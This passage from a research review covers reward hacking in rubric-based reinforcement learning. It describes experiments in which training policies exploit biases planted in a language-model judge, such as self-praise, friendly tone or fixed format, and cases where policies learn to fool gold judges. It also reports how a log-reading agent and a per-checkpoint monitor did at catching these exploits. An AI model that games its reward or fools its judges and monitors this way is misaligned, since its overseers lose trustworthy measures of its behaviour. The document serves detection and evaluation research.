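In each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing partway through training, but nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop. For medical policies of three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13 percentage points below the best checkpoint's, while stopping at the training reward's peak gave a score 0.45 to 1.81 points below it.

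The gap is measured against the rubric, so it cannot show that the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept improving until the end of training, although the judges without a rubric rated the final answers worse than the untrained model's.

### Planting a bias in the judge

With a real judge, nobody knows in advance which weaknesses a policy will find or when it will start to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed, CHERRL, in which they planted the weakness themselves. The training reward was

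score from an ordinary rubric judge + 0.5 × planted bonus,

where the bonus was 1 if a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a friendly tone, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset about following instructions.

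The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the training reward and the ordinary score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which both measures had crossed a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

The table describes the start of each of the six runs. The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that good answers had the feature more often than bad ones. The last two columns give the estimates of two detectors, which had access to the answers but not to the planted bonus.

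| Dataset and feature | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation (step) | Log-reading agent | Monitor of single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | No alert |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | No alert |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | No alert |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 283 |
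| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 332 |

On both datasets, the policy took longer to exploit features that mostly appeared in bad answers. A feature that accompanies good answers becomes more common as the policy improves, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy didn't learn the exploit in the other two runs because it rarely produced the feature. This fits Lyu and colleagues' exposure formula, in which an exploit spreads only if the policy sometimes produces it.

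Exploitation damaged the intended skill. Training on HealthBench without a planted bonus raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a planted bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The log-reading agent is a language model that can inspect any checkpoint and run its own calculations. It starts with a broad sample, forms a hypothesis about the exploit and then narrows down when the exploit began. It found all six exploits, with an average error of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents also found all six but dated them less accurately. The monitor, which looked at 16 checkpoints one at a time, missed three exploits, and a version that could also see the training reward missed three too. A friendly closing line looks suspicious only when it has spread through thousands of answers.

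All six runs in this comparison contained an exploit, so the results give no false-alarm rate. The agent had tools for spotting known kinds of shortcut, and the planted features left visible traces in the wording. Finding a plausible but false medical claim would be harder. The ordinary rubric judge was a language model, and the comparison did not measure its biases.

### The panel as auditor and as source of reward

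A panel that only audits has an advantage over the verifier, because training never rewards the policy for fooling the panel. But the panel can still miss exploits that work on judges in general. In the Meta and Yale experiment, a policy trained against smaller judges learned to fool both the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4.1. A low exploitation rate with gpt-oss-120b as the verifier could therefore mean that the policy found few exploits, or that some of its exploits also fooled the panel.

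The panel's instructions mattered as much as which models were on it. The same three models approved of the trained policy when given the rubric but preferred the untrained model without it. A fourth judge with the same rubric would probably not have revealed this failure, but removing the rubric from one of the three might have.

Liu and colleagues, who found no gain from a plain average, used pairs of judges to supply the reward, with each judge giving one mark for the whole rubric. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 as judges, the HealthBench score rose from 0.307 to 0.347 when the researchers ignored the 5 per cent of answers on which the two disagreed most. The best combination paired DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini and also gave more weight to confident marks. It scored 0.364, against 0.339 for the best single judge.

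These gains may be fragile. In a test of the cut-off on 1,000 prompts, the score was 0.314 when the researchers ignored no answers, 0.273 when they ignored 2 per cent, 0.330 at 5 per cent and 0.301 at 9 per cent. There is no obvious reason why ignoring 2 per cent should lower the score more than ignoring 9 per cent, so chance differences between training runs may be as large as the gain. On a set of science questions with known answers, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

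Liu and colleagues measured benchmark scores, not the exploitation rate. They suggest combining their training method with the panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used for checking. Neither group tried training on the verdicts of three frontier models. Cost is one obstacle, since Yang and colleagues put the price of their outside judge at about 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini. The policy might also learn to satisfy all three judges, as Zhou's policy did with a panel of small models. A developer who used the panel for the reward would need other judges, or people, to detect this.
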